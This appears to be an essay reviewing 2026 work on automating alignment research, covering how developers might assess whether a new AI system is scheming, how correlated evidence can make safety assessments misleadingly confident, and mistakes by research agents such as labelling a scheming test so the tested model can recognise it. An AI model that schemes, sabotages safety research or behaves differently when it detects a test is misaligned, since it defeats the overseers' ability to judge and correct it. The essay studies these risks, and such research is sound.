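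Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer who wants a system to design experiments that reveal whether an AI model is honest. Nobody can reliably judge such designs, so the developer trains the system on a task that seems closely related, predicting the results of existing honesty tests, which anyone can check. If those tests do not really measure honesty, the system becomes good at predicting the results of flawed tests. To find out whether this has happened, the developer would have to judge the system's experimental designs, which nobody can do reliably. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward: a theory good enough to predict what carries over from one task to the other, or better ways of judging experimental designs.

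### Judging whether a new AI system is safe

Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned with whether a developer can safely release its next AI system. They call the answer an *overall safety assessment*, meaning an estimate of the probability that the system is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They imagine each generation of AI agents doing much of the research on whether the next one is safe, with people checking the results. They argue that the assessment could look convincing but be badly wrong, even if none of the agents sabotages anything.

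One reason is that the evidence is correlated. Their example is a set of ten papers, each of which suggests that the new system is not scheming. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it is scheming. Suppose also that each paper would give a falsely reassuring result 30% of the time if the system were scheming, and that a safe system always passes. If the papers' errors are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 680,000.

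Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that the theory has a 5% chance of being false. If it is false, every paper would be reassuring whatever the system was doing. The chance of scheming after ten reassuring papers is then about 1 in 80, and an eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely change it. The error lies in how somebody combined the papers, so a reviewer may find no mistake in any of them.

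Reviewers can correct for a theory that the papers share if they notice it. Many dependencies will be less obvious, especially if copies of one model wrote all the papers. The developer could ask an agent to select the few dependencies that matter most, but would then have to trust its selection. Debate does not solve this. It breaks a claim into parts that people can judge separately, but they would still have to judge how the parts depend on one another.

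AI agents that do research may also make mistakes that human reviewers do not expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can work out that it is being tested. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake. A reviewer who looked would easily spot it, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for a reviewer to check. An error rate measured on human work would be little help with mistakes like these. Training on reviewers' approval makes this worse, because the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

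In most sciences, later results would eventually expose such errors. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin, also of the AI Security Institute, explains why that may not happen in alignment research. Researchers often have to accept less direct feedback to keep their tests safe. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but less informative. A company that wants an AI system to make money by trading can start with simulated trades and move gradually to real ones. But nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence and correct its training after the catastrophe.

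Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that people only need to build an AI researcher that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. It can then work out how to align its successors, so people do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They will be able to understand its work because it works at a human level in their own field. Leike also thinks researchers have made much of the work measurable, and that decisions which depend on taste take up only a small part of their time.

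In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. For every fault, the best method also reduced it on a test that the agents had never seen. This depended on having several different measures of the fault, because methods developed against a single measure did not carry over. These results are encouraging for faults that people already know how to test for, but Chen and colleagues distinguish these from hard-to-supervise tasks, where no agreed test exists.

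Leike admits that his team spent much of 2025 on those tasks and made little progress. A commenter on his essay objected that they cannot be separated from the rest. An agent that writes code or draws a graph makes dozens of small judgements, and copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. Leike replied that most such judgements hardly matter and that people will continue to evaluate the important results for some time. He is probably right about most of them, but a safety assessment may depend on the few that do matter, and reviewers have to know which those are.

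Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He hopes people can build a human-level AI researcher without major conceptual advances, but accepts that any argument for its safety is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

Leike's plan still begins with an overall safety assessment, because people must decide whether to trust the first automated researcher. This researcher should be easier to assess than a superintelligence, because people can read its work and are more likely to survive a mistake. How far the assessment applies to later systems depends on how continuous progress is, which Griffin identifies as a crux. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, people and trusted AI systems can keep checking whether their methods still work. After a large jump in capability, they would be relying on error rates from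 a system unlike the one they are assessing.
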